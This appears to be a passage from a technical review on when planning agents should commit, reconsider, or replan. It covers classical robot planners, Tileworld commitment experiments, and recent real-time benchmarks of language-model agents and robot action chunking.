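Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez designed a household robot that acts on an abstract plan without such bounds. It makes a rough plan, commits to it, then refines and carries out the first step before working out the rest. They argue that detailed plans for the distant future are usually wasted, because the robot can't predict exactly what will happen. They also consider the risk of committing early acceptable in a house, because few mistakes there are irreversible, there is usually room to move things out of the way, and the robot doesn't need the best possible plan.

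Their planner creates abstract steps by ignoring some of an action's requirements at first. In one example, the robot has to wash object A and put it in a storage room. The first plan has two steps, "wash A" and "put A in storage". When the planner refines the first step, it considers that A must be in the washer, then that the robot must pick A up, and then that objects B and C are in the way. The robot moves C and B, puts A in the washer and runs it before planning a path to the storage room. It never has to predict exactly where A will lie in the washer, because it plans the next step once A is there.

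When the planner refines a step, it includes the conditions that the rest of the abstract plan depends on, such as A staying clean on its way to storage. It also avoids putting objects in areas that the robot will need to keep clear. These precautions make the steps more likely to be serializable, but they don't prevent every inefficiency. After picking A up from the washer, the robot discovers that object D blocks the way to the storage room. It has to put A down, move D and pick A up again. If it had planned the whole task first, it could have moved D before picking up A and saved two actions.

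If the planner cannot serialize the steps, it solves that part of the problem again without abstraction. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez proved that the robot will reach any reachable goal if its most detailed description of the actions is correct and it can always undo what it has done. The proof covers only problems with a finite number of options, so it doesn't apply to their program, which chooses from infinitely many positions and paths and considers only a few.

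They tested the method on five simulated tasks:

| Task | Plans made | Steps in the longest plan | Steps carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two blocks | 22 | 4 | 8 |
| Wash one object | 14 | 4 | 13 |
| Wash all objects | 26 | 6 | 22 |
| Clean a six-room house | 89 | 4 | 36 |
| Clean and tidy the house | 169 | 7 | 65 |

In the largest task, the robot carried out 65 steps without ever making a plan longer than seven. Short plans take far less searching because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With three options at each step, there would be about 10³¹ sequences of 65 steps but only 2,187 sequences of seven, so 169 searches of seven steps would cover fewer than 370,000 sequences.

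Abstraction did not really help with swapping the blocks, because moving one block into place interferes with moving the other. The figures come from one representative run of each task. They are good evidence that the robot can replace one very large planning problem with many small ones, but the paper reports no running times, so they don't show how much sooner the robot finishes.

Planning in the now needs no estimates of cost, but the robot must be able to undo its mistakes. Cost bounds can protect an agent even when its actions can't be undone, but someone has to supply bounds that are correct and reasonably tight.

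### Acting with a library of methods

The Refinement Acting Engine, or RAE, which Ghallab and colleagues describe in their textbook, starts acting with even less of a plan. It uses a library of *refinement methods*, each consisting of a task, the conditions under which the method applies, and a short program for carrying out the task. The program can contain commands that the robot executes directly and smaller tasks that need further refinement. RAE picks a method that applies in the current state and works through its program step by step, sending commands to the robot immediately and refining smaller tasks only when it reaches them.

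In the book's example, a harbour robot has to fetch a container but does not know where it is. The method for fetching starts with a search, so the robot drives to the first location it has not yet seen and finds nothing. RAE then refines the remaining search into a trip to the second location, where the robot finds the container and picks it up. RAE never has a detailed plan for the whole task.

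If a method fails, RAE looks for another that applies in the current state. Some of the original alternatives may no longer apply, because the failed attempt may have moved the robot or changed its surroundings. A search program avoids this problem because it can return to an earlier choice as if nothing had happened. RAE also doesn't retry a method that has failed at the same task. The method might work later, but RAE would have to establish that whatever made it fail was no longer a problem.

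In its basic form, RAE chooses arbitrarily among the applicable methods. It checks that a method can start, but not whether the agent can finish it or how long that would take, so the agent may begin a method whose last step is impossible. Ghallab and colleagues address this by adding a planner that predicts the results of different methods before RAE chooses one. In a later version, an anytime planner can simulate the options at each decision and recommend one.

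### Measuring an unfinished plan

An interruptible planner needs a measure of quality to choose which unfinished plan to return. *Anytime Planning For Agent Behaviour* (Hawes, 2001) examined this problem for characters in computer games, where the world changes quickly and artificial intelligence typically gets about 10 percent of the processor's time.

Hawes chose a hierarchical planner because it always has a plan for the whole task, even when interrupted, though some steps may still be abstract. If a planner that works forward from the current state stops early, it returns only the beginning of a plan, which may not lead to the goal. One that works backward from the goal returns only the end of a plan, which may start from a state the agent can't reach.

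The agent then has to carry out those abstract steps. Hawes suggested giving it a simple built-in routine for each one, but was not satisfied with this. Such a routine is more likely to make mistakes when the step is very abstract, so Hawes measured the quality of a plan by how little refinement it still needed.

How much refinement a step needs depends on the situation. Clearing the top of a block takes no refinement if nothing is on it, one round if one block is on it, and two if there are two. The planner estimates the number of rounds by solving an easier problem in which actions never undo anything, and counting the rounds of actions before the desired result appears. It then adds up the estimates for all the steps in the plan.

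In tests with three and four blocks, and with a shopping trip for three items, the planner usually made its largest improvements in the first third of the run. Using the estimates to guide its search increased the share of effort spent on the branch that led to a solution by about 60 percent at best, and made no difference at worst.

Hawes's measure has a weakness that follows from the difference between refinability and detail. The planner may refine a plan almost completely, discover that it cannot work, and have to go back to a more abstract plan, which counts as lower quality. To prevent the measured quality from falling, the planner stores the best-scoring plan so far and returns it if the agent interrupts. The agent may therefore receive a plan that the planner has already found to be impossible. A less detailed plan with a real chance of working would often be more useful.

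The 2001 tests covered only the planner, because Hawes was still building the agent. *Anytime deliberation for computer game agents* (Hawes, 2004) presents a finished prototype that plays the combat game *Unreal Tournament* and adapts its behaviour under pressure. The prototype shows that an agent can act on such plans in a fast-moving game, but not how good the plans have to be.

### Two routes with a common start

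The 1977 paper *Strategy Construction using a Synthesis of Heuristic and Decision Theoretic Methods* described a program that drew up crude travel plans and then refined them. The program treated the effort of planning as part of the problem, so it was designed to plan in the best way rather than to find the best plan.

In an invented example, an agent can move before it knows whether its plan is possible. Route A takes 60 minutes but has a 0.3 chance of being blocked. The agent would find a blockage after ten minutes and need another ten to return. Route B takes 70 minutes and is always open. The agent can spend five minutes checking whether route A is open.

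| Choice | Calculation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Take route B | 70 | 70 min |
| Set off on route A | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (10 + 10 + 70) | 69 min |
| Check first, then leave | 5 + 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 | 68 min |
| Check while travelling on a stretch common to both routes | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 | 63 min |

If the routes have no stretch in common, the best choice depends on the probability p that route A is blocked. Setting off on route A takes 60 + 30p minutes on average, and checking first takes 65 + 10p. The agent should set off if p is below 0.25, check first if p is between 0.25 and 0.5, and take route B if p is higher. So in this case an abstract plan is good enough to act on if it has at least a 75 percent chance of working. If the agent would discover the blockage only after 20 minutes, the plan needs an 87.5 percent chance, because a mistake wastes more time.

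Checking first saves only one minute on average, but with a deadline of 75 minutes it raises the chance of arriving on time from 70 to 100 percent. An agent that sets off on route A without checking is late whenever the route is blocked.

If the routes share their first five minutes, the agent can leave at once even when it has little confidence in route A, as long as it knows that at least one of the two routes will work. If they share only the first three minutes, the agent can wait at the fork for two more, for an average of 65 minutes. A detour at the start that keeps both routes open may also help. If it added four minutes to whichever route the agent takes, the average would be 67 minutes, which is still better than checking before leaving.

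An agent that acts on an abstract plan should therefore prefer first moves that leave several refinements possible. Miura and Shirai's simulated robot did this when it moved closer to every point from which it might still measure the gap. But the number of options matters less than whether the agent might choose them. The parcel robot should accept some extra driving for a first move that leads toward both the main building and the tunnel, but not to keep the perimeter road open as well, because the cost bounds have already ruled that road out.

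## How often should an agent reconsider a plan it is carrying out?

Once the parcel robot has set off through the main building, it could compare that route with the others again at every junction. Each comparison takes time, and most would only confirm the choice it has made. But a robot that never reconsidered its route would keep driving toward a door that someone has since locked.

### What an adopted plan settles

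Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argued in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that an agent's plans reduce how much it has to deliberate. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can concentrate on how to get there. She can ignore options that would make her miss it and assume she will be there when she plans other things. Even an abstract plan can narrow her choices in this way.

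A plan has these benefits only if the agent does not keep reconsidering it. Bratman and colleagues proposed a design in which a *compatibility filter* discards new options that conflict with existing plans before the agent spends time weighing them. The filter must take much less computation than deliberation, so it may have to be crude. A separate *override* lists conditions under which the agent should consider a conflicting option anyway. An agent is *cautious* when a conflicting option triggers the override, and *bold* when it does not.

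Their example is Rosie, a robot sent to replace the tube in a broken computer display. If Rosie arrives and finds that someone has turned the contrast down, reconsidering is worthwhile, because turning it up is far cheaper than a new tube. If Rosie finds instead that the old tube can be repaired, comparing repair with replacement may take so long that it would be better to replace the tube as planned and go on to the next job, even if repair is slightly better. An agent can therefore be right to carry out a plan that it would have changed if it had stopped to think.

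No override gets every case right. A more sensitive one misses fewer good opportunities but causes more wasted deliberation.

### Too rarely or too often

An agent that reconsiders too rarely wastes time on a plan that no longer works, while one that reconsiders too often may achieve nothing. If the parcel robot needs 90 seconds to make a plan and restarts planning whenever something on the site changes, it will hardly move on a day when something changes every minute.

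A simple calculation shows how the two losses balance. Suppose the robot stands still for c seconds each time it reconsiders. An event that ruins its plan occurs every m seconds on average, and the robot then makes no progress until it next reconsiders. If it reconsiders every T seconds, and T is much shorter than m, the share of its time that it loses is about

c/T + T/(2m).

The loss is smallest when T = √(2cm). With c = 2 and m = 400, the robot should reconsider every 40 seconds, and it loses about 10 percent of its time. Reconsidering every 10 seconds or every 160 seconds would lose about twice as much. If the events came every 100 seconds instead, the best interval would fall to 20 seconds. So the robot should reconsider more often when its surroundings change quickly, and less often when planning is slow.

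### The Tileworld experiments

In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a test environment for such questions. An agent carries tiles to holes on a grid while avoiding obstacles, and objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets. Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) and found that committing to a plan could be effective.

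Pollack repeated and extended their work in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. The agent had more to deliberate about in the new Tileworld because it also had to refuel and build stockpiles, and it earned extra points for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. The experiment tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. Each run lasted 80,000 ticks, where one tick is the time the agent needs to move one unit of distance. The least committed agent interrupted its actions to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before completing its current plan.

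The most committed agent had the higher average score at all 11 rates, and the difference was statistically significant at nine of them. As the rate increased, the difference in scores rose to a peak and then fell. The t statistic, which compares the difference with the random variation in the scores, followed the same pattern. It was 1.1 at the slowest rate (1), 7.0 at rate 20 and 0.7 at the fastest rate (60).

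Pollack attributes the peak to two opposing effects. In a slow world, an agent has few interruptions to avoid and plenty of time to deal with them. As changes become more frequent, unnecessary deliberation does more harm, but so does ignoring a good opportunity, because the agent can complete a smaller share of its tasks. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at almost everything.

Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, found that when planning takes no time, a cautious agent, which replans before every action, can outperform a bold agent, which never replans before finishing a plan. They ran each test 25 times for 15,000 time steps, with planning taking zero, one, two or four steps. When planning was instantaneous, the bold agent did better in worlds that changed slowly, but the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of change of about 28, on a scale from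 1 to 80. Slower planning reduced the cautious agent's performance most, because with four steps of planning before each move, it could spend at most a fifth of its time moving.

The scales in the two papers are not comparable, so the figure of 28 can't be used to estimate where the order might reverse in Pollack's tests. But the results are consistent, since an agent that loses no time by replanning has much less reason to be bold.

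### Agents that choose when to reconsider

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent, which uses the value of computation to decide whether to reconsider. In their Tileworld, the agent only has to visit holes, and it keeps going toward its current hole if

d < a/n,

where d is the distance to that hole, a is the average distance to a cell on the grid, and n is the number of holes likely to have appeared since the agent last deliberated. If a is 10 and two new holes have probably appeared, the agent continues only if its current hole is less than five cells away.

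When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did better than both fixed agents at every rate of change. When planning was slower, the adaptive agent scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

The adaptive agent also became less committed as planning took longer, the opposite of what the square-root formula implies. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more holes appear during a longer planning period, so replanning sooner becomes more attractive. But the rule they used in Tileworld has no term for planning time, so the agent counted the new holes and ignored the delay. The result is therefore weak evidence that slow planners should reconsider more often. The agent also had the advantage of knowing in advance how often holes appear.

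An agent that finds a fault in its plan still has to decide how much to change. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives a threshold for the damage, below which the agent should repair the plan and above which it should make a new one. How far the damage spreads depends on how the actions are connected. If each of 12 actions depends on the one before, a fault in a randomly chosen action affects 6.5 actions on average, including the faulty one. If the same 12 actions form three independent chains of four, the average is 2.5. Plans with long chains therefore reach the threshold for replanning sooner.

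Inspecting the damage takes computation, so if damage is almost always deep, the agent should replan without inspecting it. In Tewari's model, an agent that can replan without effort has only one reason to keep a damaged plan, which is that other people or agents rely on it. This conclusion depends on a new plan always being the best one available. An agent whose plans vary in quality can replace a good plan with a worse one, however little effort replanning takes. Tewari checked the mathematics numerically but did not test the policy on working agents.

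### When to drop a goal

Reconsidering a plan may lead the agent to question the goal itself. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) specify when an agent can drop a goal. In the strictest form of commitment they define, the agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. In a weaker form, the agent may also drop the goal if its reason for having it disappears.

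The strict rule prevents an agent from giving up at the first difficulty, but it fails when the goal remains possible and the agent keeps failing to reach it. Suppose the parcel robot must hand its parcel to a technician who is walking round the site. Each time the robot arrives, she has left for another building. She might stop at any moment, so the robot never has reason to believe delivery is impossible, and it follows her until its battery runs out.

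In Tewari's model, an agent should abandon even a goal that is still possible if neither a repaired plan nor a new one is worth more than the best alternative, such as asking a person for help. To apply this rule in the technician example, the robot also has to learn from its failures. Suppose delivery is worth 100 points and each attempt subtracts 20. At first the robot is 90 percent sure that the technician is on an ordinary round, in which case each attempt has an even chance of success. Otherwise, she will stay ahead of the robot all day.

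| Failed attempts | Chance of an ordinary round | Expected value of the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 45 |
| 1 | 82% | 41 |
| 2 | 69% | 35 |
| 3 | 53% | 26 |
| 4 | 36% | 18 |

After four failures, another attempt has negative expected value, so the robot should give up. Under the strict rule it would continue, because there is still a 36 percent chance that it can deliver the parcel. A robot that weighed gains against losses but never revised its first estimate would also continue for ever, since every new attempt would still appear to be worth 45 points.

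### Goals that arrive during execution

New goals are another reason to reconsider. If a second parcel arrives while the robot is crossing the yard, the robot can keep its plan and fit the new delivery around it, or make a new plan for both deliveries from where it is. *On-line Anticipatory Planning* (Hubbe, Ruml and colleagues, 2008) calls both approaches *reactionary*, because the agent ignores a goal until it arrives. The paper's *anticipatory* planner prepares for goals that are likely to arrive.

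At each time step, the planner considers every action the agent could take next, including waiting. For each action, it draws a number of possible futures from the probability distribution of new goals. It finds the cheapest plan for each of these futures as if the agent knew in advance which goals would arrive, and averages the results. The agent then takes the action with the lowest value of

cost of the action + average cost of the best plan afterwards.

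This is much easier than planning for all the futures together, but it underestimates later costs because the real agent will not know which goals are coming.

Hubbe and colleagues tested the method on an ambulance that serves a square grid from a hospital in one corner. The reactionary planner left the ambulance at the hospital after each delivery, while the anticipatory planner moved it to the centre. On a seven-by-seven grid, if the ambulance moves along rows and columns, a random patient is on average six moves from the corner and 3.4 from the centre. With 20 sampled futures per decision, the anticipatory planner had lower costs on all three grid sizes, even when it looked only one time step ahead. With a single sampled future, it did better on the two larger grids and about equally well on the smallest.

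In another test, the agent shopped for groceries and could fill any number of orders in one trip. The anticipatory planner saved money by waiting for more orders before setting out. The saving was large when orders were frequent but mostly disappeared when they were rare, because the agent sometimes waited for orders that never came.

In both tests, the planner had the correct distribution of future goals. Hubbe and colleagues also left open how much planning time an agent should spend on goals that may never arrive.

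### How often should a language model replan?

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test with language models in *Learning When to Plan*. They had Llama 3.3 70B write a new plan at every step, at fixed intervals of two, four, eight or more steps, or never. Between plans, the model chose each action with its latest plan in view. The tasks were Crafter, a survival game similar to *Minecraft*, and a search through a network where the agent could see only the nearby part. The researchers used 100 randomly generated instances of each.

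In both tasks, the model did best when it planned at intermediate intervals, and worse when it planned at every step or never. Both environments paused while the model was writing, so delay cannot explain why planning at every step hurt performance. In the network task, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path most often, which suggests that it kept changing its plan. The researchers found a similar pattern with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in a third environment.

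A model asked to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, first on examples with varied planning intervals and then by trial and error in Crafter. It scored 0.387, against 0.379 for a 70-billion-parameter model without this training, and produced 85 percent less text. The scores are almost equal, so the main gain was reduced computation.

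Other tests favour replanning at every step. In *PilotRL* (2025), a trained language model followed instructions in the simple grid world BabyAI. Its success rate dropped by 14.96 percent when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. However, the model had been trained with a new plan at every step, which put the longer intervals at a disadvantage. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) tested a block-pushing controller that is not a language model. The controller succeeded on an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned every step, and 12.9 when it replanned every six. Frequent replanning is more useful in tasks like this, where the controller's predictions are imperfect and each push can add to the error.

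An agent can also replan in response to events, as Bratman and colleagues proposed with their override. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested this on a language-model agent that works with a partner and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts what the agent believed about it. The table gives the results for one of the test settings.

| When the agent replans | Reward | Replans per episode |
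|---|---|---|
| When the partner contradicts its beliefs | 1533 | 2.0 |
| Every ten steps | 1490 | 43 |
| When the partner finishes a subtask or holds a relevant item | 1510 | 169 |
| When a separate language model advises it | 1480 | 119 |

The agents earned similar rewards, but the one that waited for a contradiction replanned far less often. Some of the other triggers led to higher rewards in individual settings, but none did so consistently.

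Waiting for a contradiction before replanning can be risky if the agent discovers its mistakes only by making them. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared two types of language-model agents. One type guessed the missing facts, planned all the way to the goal, and replanned only when the environment rejected an action. The other planned only as far as it had observed. Their success rates were similar on 100 problems that involved finding a coin in a nine-room building. When the agents that guessed also received accurate statistics about the layout, they needed about 40 percent fewer calls to the model but attempted more actions that failed.

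The statistics came from the test problems, so they were more reliable than an agent could normally expect. Even so, the results support committing to a plan for longer when a failed action does little harm, such as a wrong click on a website that can be undone. In a chemistry laboratory, where a failed action could ruin the experiment, the extra calls may be worth making.

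## How well do language-model agents balance thinking and acting?

A language model writes its reasoning one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the more tokens it writes before acting, the later it acts. Most tests of language-model agents don't penalize this delay, because the game or website stands still until the model answers. Since late 2025, several research groups have built tests in which the world keeps changing while the model thinks.

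### A clock that counts tokens

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) made three games advance one step each time the agent generated a fixed number of tokens. If the agent has no action ready at the end of a step, the game applies a default action. The default is to keep moving in the same direction in *Freeway*, where the agent crosses lanes of traffic, and in *Snake*, where it collects apples before they disappear. In *Overcooked*, where the agent makes soup with a scripted partner, the default is to stand idle.

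Counting tokens makes the results independent of the computer that runs the model. It is also a good substitute for measuring time. When Wen and colleagues timed DeepSeek models, running time was almost exactly proportional to the number of tokens, at about 0.047 seconds per token. At that speed, an 8,000-token step takes just over six minutes, so these games are very slow by human standards.

### Reacting, planning and doing both

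Wen and colleagues compared three agents. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose one action per step. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, to write a sequence of actions, and then carried them out. The third agent, AgileThinker, runs both models in parallel. R1 reasons continuously, and near the end of each step V3 chooses an action based on the latest game state and whatever R1 has written so far, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a finished plan.

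With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, where 1 is the best score any agent achieved. In one Snake game, it went for the nearest food and trapped itself. AgileThinker's average fell only from 0.88 to 0.50. The next table shows how time pressure affected average scores on medium-difficulty games.

| Tokens per step | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
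|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent did badly when the game ran fast because it relied on stale observations from before it began reasoning. In one case, the snake moved while R1 was planning, and the agent followed the outdated plan and steered it into a wall. With 32,000 tokens per step, R1 usually finished in time, and the planning agent did slightly better than AgileThinker.

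AgileThinker's advantage does not come mainly from running two models at once. When the models had to take turns, it still scored 0.72 on Freeway, 0.58 on Snake and 0.85 on Overcooked, while the better of the other two agents scored 0.32, 0.49 and 0.37. It also came first in all three games when Wen and colleagues measured time with a real clock instead of in tokens.

But the advantage can disappear if the planner has too little time. In hard games with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 4,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker averaged 0.39 and the reactive agent 0.42. A designer also has to decide in advance how much of each step to give the fast model. Out of 8,000 tokens, the best share was about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

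### Training a model against the clock

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to decide how long to think. They used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and the games Snake and Frogger, the second of which involves crossing traffic. The final time limits ranged from 400 tokens per step down to 50. If the model is still reasoning when a step ends, the program records a null action and the game continues.

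The model learned by trial and error, as in ordinary reasoning training, but with three changes:

- **Real-time data:** the model practises in games that keep moving while it reasons.
- **Separate observing and acting:** the program adds each new state to the model's input as soon as it occurs, even in the middle of the reasoning, so the model can still revise its choice.
- **A time curriculum:** practice begins at 1,600 tokens per step and speeds up every 40 training steps. To get down to 50 tokens after 640 training steps, the limit shrinks by about a fifth each time.

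The table shows the share of available reward the model earned in Snake as Schneider and colleagues added these changes one after another. The last column gives its share in a version of the game it had not seen in training.

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waits | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| With real-time data | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
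| With separate observing and acting | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| With a time curriculum | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Most of the gain at 50 tokens per step came from practising in a moving game. Giving the model new observations while it reasoned helped most at 200 tokens, perhaps because it then had time to use them. The curriculum made a large difference under greater pressure but added little on the new task at 50 tokens.

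In both games, the model trained in an environment that pauses while it thinks lost at least 97 percent of its reward under high time pressure. In a new Frogger task with 50 tokens per step, it lost every game because it failed to act in time. A model trained with a fixed cap on its reasoning always acted in time but lost 76 percent of its games through bad moves. The model trained with all three changes won 69 percent of its games, lost 19 percent by failing to act in time, and lost 12 percent through bad moves.

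### Why the two studies disagree

When Wen and colleagues cut off R1's reasoning at a fixed limit, its average score was 0.01, far below the reactive agent's 0.39. The cut usually left it without a valid action. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, capped reasoning was the strongest alternative to their method and matched it at 400 tokens per step.

Training probably explains much of this difference. Schneider and colleagues trained their model with the cap in place and made it output an action when it reached the limit, so it could learn to use a short budget. R1 was not trained this way. Even after training, an agent with a fixed cap can never think for several steps when it is safe to do so. In the new Frogger task, the capped model won 97 percent of games at 400 tokens per step but only 28 percent at 200. The model with all three changes won 92 percent at 200.

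The studies also disagree about AgileThinker, which earned only 18 percent of the reward on average when Schneider and colleagues tested it on new tasks. They built it from the 4-billion-parameter model trained in games that wait for the agent to act, and gave it at most 400 tokens per step. Wen and colleagues used much larger models and at least 4,000 tokens, and also found that AgileThinker did poorly when its fast model had only 500 tokens, which is more than Schneider and colleagues allowed for a whole step.

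The later result is therefore weak evidence against AgileThinker with large models and a slower clock. The earlier result doesn't show that an agent needs two models if a single model has been trained under time pressure. Neither study trained a large model under time pressure.

### Frontier models in real time

Small games leave out much of what makes real tasks difficult. The agents in both studies chose from a few actions, received the state of the game as text and could start again after a crash. A token clock also doesn't count the time needed to process images or send data over a network. The curriculum requires slowing the world down, which is possible only in a simulation.

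Three benchmarks from October 2026 test much stronger models, and two of the benchmarks use images. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 50 web and game tasks, such as winning a live auction or dodging obstacles. When the world kept changing while the models thought, the best of 12 models completed 44 percent of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 36 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 70 percent when the world paused while it thought and 14 percent when the world kept changing.

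Slow servers explain only part of that drop. Tang and colleagues also ran the tasks with a clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens, regardless of server speed, and Opus 5 completed 30 percent of them.

In games, people succeeded 72 percent of the time and the best model 32 percent. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and people 7 percent, possibly because people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules, which would make acting quickly less useful.

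*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) ran 100 small visual games at different speeds. The table shows the percentage that GPT-6 Astra solved at two levels of reasoning.

| Speed of the game | Low reasoning effort | Very high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 | 9 |
| 64 times slower | 42 | 57 |
| Paused while the model reasons | 58 | 75 |

The extra reasoning added 17 points when the game paused while the agent reasoned, and one point when it did not. These games are hard for people too. One of the researchers tried 20 of them for the first time and solved nine.

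A slow model also gets fewer chances to act. In *OmniGameArena* (2026), each player made about 18 moves per game when the clock ran during its decisions, compared with a normal allowance of about 42.

### Thinking for too long

When the world paused while models reasoned, higher reasoning effort improved the results of all six models that Tang and colleagues tested at more than one setting. With the token clock, higher effort cut Opus 5's success rate from 44 to 30 percent but raised Kimi-K3's from 24 to 36 percent. So a designer can't find the right setting from a model's performance profile alone.

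Tang and colleagues used an AI judge to classify 2,326 failed attempts. In 19 percent, the model failed mainly because it did not adjust its reasoning to the time available. In a board game with ten seconds per move, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the deadline but spent 12.5 seconds on its first move, repeatedly checking the coordinates. In another 13 percent, the model acted when it should have waited or waited when it should have acted. Three fast models whose reasoning effort can't be adjusted rarely thought for too long, but they acted or waited at the wrong time in 26 percent of their failures.

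Researchers had already reported overthinking in tasks where the environment does not change while the agent thinks. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) analysed 4,018 attempts by language-model agents and found that more overthinking was correlated with fewer resolved issues. A difficult problem could cause both long reasoning and failure, so the correlation does not show that overthinking caused the failures. Signs of overthinking included planning at length without acting and giving up based on internal reasoning alone. Models trained to reason had overthinking scores nearly three times as high as those of other models. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 overthought most often in online shopping tasks.

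The models in those two studies are now old. Newer results suggest that long reasoning often improves a decision, but current models are poor at judging when the decision will come too late.

### Doing the slow thinking in advance

An agent can avoid some of the delay by preparing its responses before it needs them. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write and run programs, its success rate at normal speed rose from 9 to 31 percent. In a game with a rotating keyboard, its program located the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. In versions of the games that didn't require real-time action, programs raised the success rate only from 66 to 74 percent.

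Writing a program to choose moves works only if the model can foresee what the program will have to do. Programs written by R1 scored 0.94 on Freeway with 32,000 tokens per step, because a simple search is enough to cross the road. They scored 0.21 on Snake, because they looked only a few moves ahead and could not detect later traps.

In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a slow model to teach a fast one. Their benchmark has 180 tasks in six types of game, scored from 0 to 100 with partial credit. The slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, took about 19 seconds per response, and the fast model, Jev, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types when the games paused for each response. When the games kept moving, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points and Jev averaged 13.51.

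Even a short delay can make a safe action unsafe. In one Snake game, the model took 824 milliseconds to answer, while the game advanced every 667 milliseconds. A left turn was safe when the model observed the game, but by the time the snake turned, it had moved down a row, and it hit a deadly object.

Between attempts, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote short instructions for Jev. Pan and colleagues kept the instructions only if they raised Jev's score on separate games. After two rounds, Jev's average rose to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game, and Jev never had to wait for GPT-6.1-sol during play. Instructions based only on past failures, without testing corrections, did not raise the average. The method therefore needs games that GPT-6.1-sol can pause and replay, which rules out most physical tasks.

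A small model built for a single task may not need a teacher. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) compared a 1.3-million-parameter network with much larger language models in a shooting game. The network responded in 29 milliseconds and survived slightly longer than the best language model. However, the test covered only three to ten games per model and did not include the strongest models of 2026.

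### Robots that compute the next movement during the current one

Many robots now use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), such a model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds to respond, while the robot's joints need a new command at least every 20 milliseconds. The model therefore predicts a *chunk* of future commands, typically covering half a second to two seconds, and the robot can carry out one chunk while the model computes the next.

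However, the next chunk is based on an image taken before the computation began, and it may not fit the movement in progress. If the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, switching between them can cause a violent jerk.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this by treating part of the old chunk as a commitment. If the model needs δ milliseconds and each command lasts Δt, the robot will carry out about

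d = δ/Δt

more commands before the new chunk is ready. With a delay of 120 milliseconds and 20 per command, d is six. The method, called *real-time chunking*, fixes the first six commands of the new chunk to those the robot will already have carried out, and the model fills in the rest to follow on from them. The old chunk continues to influence the next few commands, but less and less, so the later ones can respond to the new image. The chunk has to be at least 2d commands long. A chunk of 50 commands therefore allows a delay of up to half a second.

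Black and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with a real two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match and making a bed. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow the robot's progress. A robot that stopped to compute each chunk became steadily slower as the delay grew. Averaging the old and new chunks made the arms shake so much that the safety stop halted them. *Pixel* (2026), a mobile robot system, uses a version of real-time chunking that trains the model to continue from the fixed commands.

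Real-time chunking did less well in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026), which compared methods using a different robot model and simulated tasks. With a delay of 20 commands, its success rate fell from about 75 to 20 percent. When the robot switched to each new chunk without any correction, the success rate was even lower, falling from about 61 percent to between 10 and 12 percent.

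A small additional network that adjusts every command using the latest image gave the best results at longer delays. Its success rate fell only from about 70 to 58 percent. It does a similar job to AgileThinker's fast model, correcting the output of a slower model that has not received the latest state. Real-time chunking was slightly better with little or no delay, so the choice of method depends on how slow the main model is.

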